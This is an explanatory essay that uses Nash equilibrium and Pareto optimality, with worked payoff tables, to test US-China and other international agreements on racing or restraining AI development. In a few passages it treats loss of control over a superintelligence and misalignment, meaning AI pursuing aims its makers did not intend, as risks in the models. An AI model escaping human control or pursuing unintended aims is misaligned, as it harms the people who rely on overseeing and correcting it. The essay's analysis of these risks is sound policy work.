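# Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality as tests of international AI agreements

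## What the two tests ask of an agreement

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Writers on international AI policy use two of its ideas to judge agreements between states. Nash equilibrium tests whether an agreement is stable, meaning that no state would gain by breaking it alone. Stability matters because no world authority can force a powerful state to keep a promise about how fast it develops AI. Pareto optimality tests for waste. An agreement is wasteful if another available arrangement would leave some party better off and none worse off. States that race to outdo each other may create this kind of waste, because they may all end up in more danger and with no more advantage than if they had gone slowly together.

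People often confuse Nash equilibrium with Pareto optimality. States may break an agreement even if it benefits all of them. There may also be a better outcome than a race, even when any state that slowed down alone would be worse off.

### The parts of a game

A game has players, here mostly states, and each player has a set of strategies. A strategy is a plan for every situation the player might meet. In the simplest models, each state moves once, so its strategy is a single choice. It can race (develop AI faster with less care) or restrain (keep to the agreed safer pace).

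The players' choices together produce an outcome, and each player assigns it a payoff, which is a number that ranks the outcome for that player, with risks already averaged in. Suppose a state values reaching advanced AI first at 10 and second at 2. If it has an even chance of being first or second, its payoff is 6. A payoff can reflect anything the state cares about, including safety, prestige or the fate of other countries. Payoffs can't be compared across states, so two states with payoffs of 6 are not necessarily equally well off.

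A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If *s*ᵢ is player *i*'s strategy, *s*₋ᵢ is everyone else's, and *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, then *s*ᵢ is a best response to *s*₋ᵢ when *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) for every other strategy *t*ᵢ available to the player. A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the others do, so a player that has one does not need to guess its rival's intentions.

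A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which every choice is a best response to the rest. No player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs, so two states may stay in an equilibrium that both wish to leave.

Nash equilibrium is named after the mathematician John Nash, who published the idea in 1950 in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. He proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may also choose at random between their strategies. In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), he worked out the theory for players who act independently, and suggested studying negotiation in the same way, by treating each step of the bargaining as a move in a larger game. States drafting a treaty are roughly in the position of such players, since nothing binds them except what they will later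 want to do.

Pareto optimality is older and comes from economics. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and an outcome is Pareto optimal when no such change is feasible. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto set out the idea in his *Manual of Political Economy* of 1906. On Pareto's account, a society has reached such a point when any small step away from it pleases some members only by displeasing others. This let him judge an economy without adding up different people's satisfaction, which has no agreed unit. However, a Pareto optimal outcome may be unfair, and the parties may not stay at it once they reach it.

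### Two states and four outcomes

Two states, A and B, each choose whether to race or restrain. Each cell below gives A's payoff first, then B's. The payoffs follow from a model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon built at the research organisation RAND (*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025), with the harm that racing does to both sides set at 1.

| | B restrains | B races |
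|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6: Pareto optimal | 3, 7: Pareto optimal |
| **A races** | 7, 3: Pareto optimal | 5, 5: Nash equilibrium |

If B restrains, A gets 7 by racing and 6 by restraining. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy and, by symmetry, B's as well. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual racing, which gives each state 5, although both prefer mutual restraint, which gives each 6. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma.

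Mutual racing is also the only outcome that fails the Pareto test. The two outcomes in which only one side races pass it, because the lone racer gets 7 and would get less in any other outcome.

If the harm rises from 1 to 3 and nothing else changes, every outcome in which at least one state races becomes worse by 2 for both states.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6: Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimal | 1, 5: neither |
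| **A races** | 5, 1: neither | 3, 3: Nash equilibrium |

If B restrains, A now does better by restraining too, with 6 against 5. If B races, A still does better by racing, with 3 against 1. Neither state has a dominant strategy. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both states prefer restraint. The usual name for this game is a stag hunt. (It has one more equilibrium, in which each state chooses at random and restrains with probability two-thirds. That is worth about 4.3 to each, so it also fails the Pareto test.)

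The two tests are independent, and the tables include every combination of results. Mutual restraint in the stag hunt is stable and efficient. Mutual racing is stable but inefficient in both games. Mutual restraint in the prisoner's dilemma is efficient but unstable, because either state can raise its payoff from 6 to 7 by racing. If only one state races in the stag hunt, the outcome is neither stable nor efficient, because either state could do better by switching and both would prefer mutual restraint.

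Mutual restraint is worth 6 to each state in both games. It is stable in only one of them because the games differ in what a state would get by racing alone, an outcome that never happens if everyone complies. To tell whether an agreement will hold, one has to compare what each state gets from complying with what it could get from its best opportunity to cheat.

### Three uses of an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium can be used as a prediction, a minimum condition for a treaty, or advice. Each use requires different assumptions, and people arguing about AI races switch between these uses without saying so.

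As a prediction, the claim is that states will end up at the equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues use it this way when they write that any attempt to coordinate on restraint "is likely to fail" if the gains from being first outweigh the risks. The prediction is sound only if the analyst has the payoffs right and the states choose by them. If there is no dominant strategy, each state must also guess correctly what the other will do. In a stag hunt, meeting all these conditions still does not determine the outcome, because mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.

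Equilibrium had a mixed record as a prediction from the start. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND and had two acquaintances, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play it a hundred times for small sums. In a single round, the equilibrium is for both players to choose selfishly, the counterpart of racing. Both did so in only 14 rounds, and both cooperated in 60. Nash objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game in which each can respond to the other's earlier moves. His objection is fair, but it also applies to states, which rarely meet only once.

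Nash equilibrium can serve as a minimum condition for a treaty without predicting what states will do. If the conduct a treaty prescribes is not an equilibrium, at least one member has a standing reason to break it. An agreement is self-enforcing if its members keep it out of their own interest, with no outside authority to compel them, and nearly all agreements among powerful states are of this kind.

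The game to examine is then the one the treaty creates, with its inspections and penalties, rather than the earlier one. Suppose a treaty added a penalty of 2 to the prisoner's dilemma above for racing while the other side restrains. The lone racer's payoff would fall from 7 to 5, below the 6 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint would become an equilibrium. But mutual racing would remain one too, because a state facing a racer would still get 5 by racing and only 3 by restraining. The treaty would meet the condition but could still collapse, so the condition is only a minimum.

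Advice is the hardest of the three to get right. The idea is sound advice for one government that knows what its rival will do, because it can't do better than a best response. But if both governments in a prisoner's dilemma follow it, they get 5 each when 6 was possible. "Racing is the equilibrium, therefore we should race" may be good advice for a state that can't influence its rival, but it is poor advice for two states that are negotiating and can change the payoffs before they choose. Abraham and colleagues have negotiating states in mind when they look for "levers" that could steer the race towards better outcomes. In a stag hunt, the advice to a single state depends on what it believes about the other, so evidence of the other side's intentions can be as useful as a penalty.

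### What there is to judge in December 2026

States have so far agreed to very little that could fail either test. The most concrete step came during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House's account matches the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), except that it uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would call for the channel or what notice each side would give. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American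 leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, and Trump used the summit to oppose global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round, since neither outlet mentions a session or any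 document from one.

None of this obliges either state to develop AI more slowly, so the choice between racing and restraint is largely unchanged. One could test the narrower question of whether a state whose own model had gone badly wrong would gain by keeping quiet, given that the other side reports its incidents. Until the two governments define an incident, keeping quiet is not a breach. Bessent said that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", which amounts to a claim that neither side would gain by breaking it. That may be true of a decision to launch a major operation. It seems less likely to be true if a force that waits for human approval loses to one that does not.

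Britain's proposal is at an earlier stage. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham put forward a "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and the leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year. The government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law in Britain, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. These are only headings, and neither test is useful until a draft specifies who must report what, who does the checking, and what happens if a state refuses.

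Private researchers have gone much further and proposed verified limits on AI development itself. The best-known plan of 2026 is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as both a scenario and a recommendation. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) lists the main terms. The two countries would regulate AI jointly, track 98.5% of AI chips through audited sites, and monitor data centres. AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s the two countries would pause at models as capable as a human genius, use the pause for safety research, and then deploy millions of them.

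*A short summary of AI 2040* describes Plan A as a slowdown during which safety research continues, and distinguishes it from Plan S, a complete and permanent pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stricter terms than Plan A. It would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while preserving access to current, beneficial applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used for training and check compliance by tracking chips and how they are used.

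These plans do ask states to restrain themselves, so both tests apply in full. The Pareto claim for Plan A is close to what Kokotajlo told Semafor, that to benefit from the growth AI promises, "you need to avoid the risks involved". The Nash claim appears in the Planned Obsolescence blog post *Total research transparency would be nice*, which describes the plan as an arms control deal that frees each country from worry about the other "cutting corners and racing ahead". Whether it would do so depends on what a state could secretly build with the 1.5% of chips that nobody tracks, and how soon the other side would notice. The answer could also change while the agreement is in force. According to the same summary, the verification technology would take one or two years to develop, and the plan assumes about ten years before untrackable computing power becomes feasible.

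## Nash equilibrium as a test of compliance

Suppose two states have promised to restrain their AI development, and one of them is keeping its promise. The agreement fails the Nash test if the other would do better by racing.

Writers on AI have reached opposite answers, mostly because they start from different payoffs. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* made the general point in 2018 that the variables behind the payoffs determine which game two AI powers are playing, and so how likely they are to cooperate.

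### What a lone racer gains

The one-shot model that Abraham and colleagues built at RAND needs only four numbers. Two states choose once, at the same time, and neither sees the other's choice. Exactly one of them will be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first gets a payoff of *A*. The other gets *B*, which is normally smaller but still positive, because it can adopt the technology later. (*A* and *B* are prizes in this model, not the names of states.)

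If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the restrained state still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one-half. The fourth number is *c*, the harm that each state suffers if either of them races. It covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers. It is an average, so a 5% chance of a disaster with a harm of 20 gives a *c* of 1.

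One state's payoffs are then as follows.

| Its own choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Race** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

Take a state whose rival restrains. Subtracting the top payoff in that column from the bottom one gives what the state gains by racing:

(1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* − (*A* + *B*)/2 = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

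Racing raises the state's chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, and coming first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*. The expected benefit of racing is therefore *k* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the expected loss is *c*. If *k* exceeds *c*, a state gains overall by breaking its promise and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but if *c* exceeds *k*, it loses overall and the game is a stag hunt.

With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, racing alone raises the chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. The prizes differ by 8, so *k* is 2. If *c* is 1, the game is the prisoner's dilemma already shown, in which a lone racer gets 7 instead of 6. If *c* is 3, the game is the stag hunt, in which a lone racer gets 5 instead of 6.

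In the other column, where the rival races, a state bears the shared cost *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels when its two payoffs are compared and racing is better by exactly *k*. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium in this model however large *c* is. This result depends on the strong assumption that a single racer brings the whole cost on everyone, even if the careful state comes first, so a state that restrains itself alone gains no safety.

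People who think a race is unavoidable often consider only this column of the table. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the rational move is to ignore the risk of extinction, because everyone shares the risk but only the winner gets the prize. In this model, that is correct for a state whose rival is already racing. It does not follow when the rival is showing restraint, because the state would then create the risk itself by racing. It would also bear *c* in full, since the rival's suffering does not reduce its own loss.

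The formula for *k* also shows what negotiators can change besides states' fear of AI. When *c* is 1, mutual restraint fails the test. But if the states agree to share the benefits and *B* rises from 2 to 7, *k* falls to 0.75. If limits on computing power make cheating less effective and *x* rises from 0.25 to 0.4, *k* falls to 0.8. Either change turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, although AI is as dangerous as before. Even if a lone racer were certain to win, *k* would be only half the gap between the prizes, and half the gap is 4 in this example. If the shared cost is higher than that, mutual restraint is an equilibrium no matter how much faster racing is.

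Abraham and colleagues list several ways in which their assumptions might fail, and some of them would change the answer completely. A follower might copy the leader cheaply and end up better off. With *B* above *A*, *k* is negative and restraint is dominant. Racing might also cause small accidents, and a public backlash could then slow the racer down. The two states might have different prizes and costs, in which case one could be in a prisoner's dilemma while the other would happily comply. (A version of the model in which the states choose again and again brings in retaliation as well.)

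### When two racers do more harm than one

The same list includes the possibility that the risk is greater if both states race. This seems likely as a matter of common sense, because either of two hurried programmes could go wrong and a close contest leaves less time for testing. If each state loses an extra 3 when both race, and *c* stays at 1, only one cell of the prisoner's dilemma changes.

| | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
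|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 6, 6: Pareto optimal | 3, 7: Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimal |
| **State 1 races** | 7, 3: Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimal | 2, 2: neither |

A state facing a restrained rival still prefers to race, for 7 instead of 6. But a state facing a racer now prefers to restrain, for 3 instead of 2. This is the game of Chicken. It has two equilibria without randomness, and in each of them exactly one state races. (In a third, each state races half the time, so both race in one case out of four.)

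Mutual restraint fails the compliance test in Chicken just as it does in the prisoner's dilemma, and by the same margin, but the agreement would break down differently. Each state wants to be the only one that races, and it can achieve this by convincing the other that it will race whatever happens. A public commitment to winning is therefore a useful bargaining move, but the result is disastrous if both states make one.

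If *d* is the extra cost when both states race, a state whose rival races gains *k* − *d* by racing too. If both costs are positive, two comparisons therefore determine the game.

| | *d* is below *k* | *d* is above *k* |
|---|---|---|
| ***c* is below *k*** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| ***c* is above *k*** | Stag hunt | Restraint is dominant |

Abraham and colleagues treat Chicken as unrealistic. According to their appendix, it requires that restraint make a state more likely to come first, and that either second place be worth more than first or the cost of racing be negative. Their algebra implies a stricter condition, because when *d* is zero, Chicken always requires a negative *c*. They are therefore right to dismiss Chicken within their own model, but this depends on the strong assumption that a second racer adds no danger.

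### A model in which restraint protects on its own

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that one racing state is enough to cause catastrophe. In their model, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so there is no catastrophe if a restrained state wins, even if the loser was racing. A state that holds back while its rival races therefore keeps some chance of a safe outcome, and restraint can be its best response.

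The model has five quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the leading state is ahead. It is 0 when the two are equal.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win. If *C* is 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
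- *s* is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a restrained state and 0.85 for a racer, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.
- σ sets how far the result of the contest depends on luck. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always builds it in their formulas.

State *i*'s payoff against state *j* is its chance of winning times [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*], plus its chance of losing times [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). When only one state races, racing multiplies its odds of winning by e^β, where β = (1 − *s*)/σ. The 15% is both the danger of racing and the source of the extra speed, so increasing the danger also increases the speed.

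Setting the payoffs from racing and restraining equal, and solving for *C*, gives two thresholds. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. It does best to restrain against a restrained rival if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−β))/(1 − *s*) − 1

and against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*(1 − *P*)(e^β − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Suppose two states are equally capable, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. *P* is 0.5 and β is 1.5, so racing alone multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5. The racer wins 82% of the time and the restrained state 18%. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once losing control is 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good (the first threshold), and restraint becomes dominant at 8.86 times (the second).

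The payoffs at three values of *C* show the change from one game to the next.

| *C* | Both restrain | Lone racer | Lone restrainer | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Restraint is dominant |

Roussel and colleagues sort the possibilities into four "worlds" by which outcomes are equilibria. In Preemption, the only equilibrium is mutual racing. In Trust, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. In Safe Harmony, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. In Subversion, the leading state restrains and the trailing state races. Equally capable states pass from Preemption to Trust to Safe Harmony as *C* rises, and the table's rows show one example of each.

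Both thresholds fall when there is less to win. If *W* drops from 1 to 0.7, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall if luck matters more, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Subversion requires a capability gap between the states, and the size of the gap affects whether the leader also races. With *C* held at 2, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when the states are equally capable. With a gap of 0.1, the state behind has a 27% chance of winning a slow contest and can raise it to 62% by racing alone. It therefore races, the leader does best to race too, and mutual racing is the only equilibrium. With a gap of 0.2, the state behind still races, because doing so raises its chance from 12% to 38%. The leader now restrains, because it would still win 62% of the time, and safely.

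This bears on a disagreement about whether a close contest makes mutual restraint easier or harder. Goldstein and Salib argued in Lawfare in March 2025 that the closer the game, the more sense it makes to declare a truce. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners peaks when the states are neck and neck, but their formulas support Goldstein and Salib more than that remark suggests. The value of *C* at which mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium is lowest when the states are exactly equal and rises with the gap, because the state behind has less to hope for from a slow contest. With these numbers, the range of *C* over which mutual racing is the only equilibrium is widest at a gap of about 0.13, a modest lead that the state behind could close by cheating.

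### Going slowly and stopping

Roussel and colleagues call the restrained choice a pause or a moratorium, but a state that "pauses" in their model still wins the race 18% of the time against an equally capable state that races. If both states pause, one of them is certain to build superintelligence safely. A mutual pause in the model is therefore slow development that always succeeds, which is much more attractive than a halt.

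The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* models an actual halt. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it, that side either wins or loses control, and losing control is a disaster for both. Let *q* be the chance of losing control, and let the disaster be *m* times as bad as winning is good. Racing against a halted rival is better than halting only if 1 − *q* exceeds *qm*, or *q* is below 1/(1 + *m*). When *q* is above this threshold, which is 10% if *m* is 9, the game is a stag hunt.

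With the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues use, a halt passes the test only if the disaster is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. This figure uses the post's scale, which counts losing to a rival as a loss. Roussel and colleagues count losing as 0, and on their scale the figure is about 2.3, compared with 1.6 for slow development. A halt is harder to sustain than slow development because a lone racer faces no competition from states that have stopped.

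However, a halt has one advantage: it is weakened less than an agreement to go slowly by the fear of losing the race, which is behind most arguments for racing. In the post's model of a halt, how bad it would be to lose does not affect whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium, because a state does not lose if both comply or if it races alone. Under an agreement to go slowly, one state still comes second even if both comply. Once a state suspects its rival of cheating, the fear of losing matters under both agreements.

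### Who thinks which game is being played

The best-known case against a treaty comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he assumes that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. In a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he adds that a state a few months behind might never catch up, and that "breakout" from an agreement would be too easy. In RAND's terms, he thinks *A* − *B* is enormous and *x* is close to zero.

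Aschenbrenner does not deny the danger, so his conclusion holds only if *k* still exceeds *c*, and he does not compare the two. He also gives two reasons why a state would break out: the incentive to race and the fear that others will act on that incentive. If the incentive is the main reason, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and treaties can't work. But if states would break out mainly from fear, the game is a stag hunt, and a treaty can work if inspections are good enough to show each side that the other is complying.

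Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept his premise of a decisive military advantage and try to use it to refute him. They also assume that states are rational, know what superintelligence could do, and care above all about survival. Rivals would then see one state's project as a mortal threat and might attack or sabotage it. The racing state could avoid this risk only if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals did not understand the stakes or thought they could win the race themselves. If the project escaped attack and sabotage, the state would have to control a system able to defeat a superpower's armies, just when a rapid jump in capability made control hardest. Even if the system stayed under control, whoever ran it could overturn the state's own political order.

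They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if only it races and 0 if only it holds back. (Their printed table fits their description only if each cell lists the second state's payoff first.) These numbers illustrate the claim but are not evidence for it. A decisive advantage makes the race more dangerous but also makes winning more valuable, and a prisoner's dilemma remains one if *k* and *c* both double.

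The argument depends mainly on the premise that states want survival more than supremacy. If they do, winning a race is worth little more to them than having no race, and a modest risk outweighs the gain. The argument is much weaker if a government wants supremacy for its own sake. The danger to a country's political order is also an unreliable deterrent, since the people who decide to race may expect to end up with the power.

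Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state that cares only about its survival would still race to build superintelligence. The United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. The same state would comply with an agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the agreement.

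*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also challenges the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails for AGI because making it and "firing" it are the same action. Ash thinks an agreement makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. Under the post's formula, the threshold is 50% only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. Few people would weigh the two equally, although one commenter on the post pointed out that someone who expects to escape ageing by building superintelligence quickly might value winning very highly.

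Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also arrive at the stag hunt, but by a different argument. They treat a two-party race as a game of Chicken, like the cliff-edge contest in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, and say that this game applies to goods that only one side can enjoy and that neither can keep from the other. AI has the opposite properties. OpenAI can shut out Chinese users, but one country's use of a model such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run, does not stop another country from using it. Babic and Wong infer that countries would gain more by cooperating than by going alone, through trade and fewer dangerous misunderstandings.

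This argument works better for commerce than for superintelligence. Two countries can use the same model, but they can't both have a military advantage over each other, and Aschenbrenner thinks the race is about that advantage. The type of good also doesn't determine which game the states are playing. In a stag hunt, a state does worse by racing alone than it would if all states showed restraint, and Babic and Wong do not show that this is true of developing the most advanced systems.

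In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the most recent paper on this side, Martin and Kelly (November 17, 2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. This can mean that restraint is rational for a state that expects the other to restrain, as in a stag hunt, or that it is rational whatever the other state does. The second, stronger claim holds only if restraint is dominant, which in the equal-capability example above requires a *C* of nearly 9 instead of 1.6. A government that read the thesis in the stronger sense might see little need for inspections.

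Two other papers from 2026 find a prisoner's dilemma but also a way to escape it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, begins with a one-shot game between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend). The outcome again depends on how *k* compares with *c*, but in a game with more moves.

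In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to any number of players and proves that universal defection is the only equilibrium and that it is inefficient. A computer has checked the proof. The result applies to AI development only if the payoffs there are those of a prisoner's dilemma, and the proof does not show whether they are.

### The numbers the test needs

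In RAND's model, a promise of restraint passes the Nash test if *c* is greater than *k* and fails if it is less. No one, including the writers above, has measured *c* or *k*.

The value of coming first, *k*, is the easiest of these quantities to confuse with something people have estimated. Abraham and colleagues cite a figure of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year for what AI could be worth to the world economy. But *k* depends on the difference between coming first and coming second. If the technology spreads quickly, that difference could be small even though the total is huge. No one has estimated *x*, because no two states have run this race with only one of them cutting corners.

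Roussel and colleagues base their estimate of the danger on surveys of experts. They report that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control, and they assume a 15% risk for a racer. Such surveys cover advanced AI in general, but the model requires an estimate of the extra risk that comes from racing. Roussel and colleagues get this estimate by assuming that restraint reduces the risk to zero. If careful development still carried a 5% risk, restraint would reduce the risk by less and the thresholds would be higher.

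*C* is partly a matter of values, since it measures how bad losing control of AI would be relative to the benefit of winning. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see *C* as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but it is not enough to determine whether any government's *C* is above or below 1.6, and the US and Chinese governments may estimate it differently.

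## When racing and restraint are both equilibria

In a stag hunt, mutual restraint and mutual racing both pass the Nash test. An agreement can therefore pass the test and still never take hold, because if two states are already racing, neither has a reason to stop alone.

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to choose between equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player gets more in it than in any other equilibrium. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is always payoff-dominant. Risk dominance depends on which strategy is safer for a player who is unsure what the other will do. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy does better when the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy.

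Payoff dominance and risk dominance often conflict. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, give the example of a bet that pays $10,000 if a second person accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that person declines. Both people do best if both accept, but accepting makes sense only for someone more than 90% sure that the other will accept. Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first in such cases, but Harsanyi later switched to risk dominance alone, as Charness (2000) recounts in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*.

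### How sure a state must be of its rival

In the stag hunt built from RAND's model, *k* (the expected benefit of racing alone) is 2 and *c* (the shared harm from racing) is 3. If a state believes its rival will show restraint with probability *q*, restraint is worth 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to that state and racing is worth 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*). Restraint is worth more only if *q* is above two-thirds.

More generally, restraint is better by *c* − *k* if the rival restrains, and racing is better by *k* if the rival races. A state should therefore restrain if *q*(*c* − *k*) > (1 − *q*)*k*, which simplifies to *q* > *k*/*c*. This threshold follows from the payoffs in Abraham and colleagues' model, but it is not one of their results.

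If each state thinks the other is equally likely to race or show restraint, the expected payoff is 3.5 for restraint and 4 for racing. Racing is therefore risk-dominant, although both states prefer mutual restraint. Restraint becomes risk-dominant only when *c* is more than twice *k*.

| *c*, with *k* = 2 | Confidence needed to restrain | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 80% | Racing |
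| 3 | 67% | Racing |
| 4 | 50% | Neither |
| 5 | 40% | Restraint |
| 10 | 20% | Restraint |

Two writers can therefore agree that the AI race is a stag hunt and still disagree about whether restraint is wise. With Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, a state should choose restraint if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint between equally capable states becomes an equilibrium when losing control is 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good, but by the same calculation it becomes risk-dominant only when that ratio reaches about 2.9.

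Treaty penalties have to be larger for the same reason. In the prisoner's dilemma with *c* = 1, any penalty above 1 for racing alone makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. With a penalty of 1.1, however, a state gains only 0.1 by complying if its rival complies, and loses 2 by complying if its rival cheats. Each state would have to be more than 95% sure that the other will comply for its own compliance to be worthwhile. The penalty must exceed 3 before restraint is risk-dominant.

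If the two states have different payoffs, the test is to multiply what each would lose by unilaterally leaving an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Suppose one state still puts *c* at 3 while the other fears a harm of 5. They would lose 1 and 3 by leaving mutual restraint, a product of 3. Each would lose 2 by leaving mutual racing, a product of 4. Racing is therefore still risk-dominant in this example, despite the second state's greater fear.

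### How small doubts can lead to racing

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derived the same criterion from tiny doubts about payoffs, without the seemingly arbitrary assumption of even odds about a rival's choice. In a global game, chance picks the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a slight error. The players rule out any strategy that is worse than another whatever the rival does, then any that becomes worse once those are gone, and so on. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in two-by-two games, as the errors shrink towards zero, this process leaves only the risk-dominant choice.

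For example, suppose that in the RAND model both states know that *k* is 2, all values of *c* seem equally likely beforehand, and each state privately estimates *c* with an error of up to 0.1. A state with an estimate of 1.9 races whatever it expects its rival to do, because it thinks the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state with an estimate of 2.05 would prefer mutual restraint, but to hold back it would need to be about 98% sure that its rival will too. The rival's estimate has a fair chance of being below 2, so this state also races.

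A state with a slightly higher estimate now has to worry that a rival at 2.05 will race, and the same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates. At each step, a state on the boundary thinks its rival is as likely to have a lower estimate as a higher one. It therefore sees at least an even chance that the rival will race, which is enough to make it race too until *c* reaches about 4, or twice *k*.

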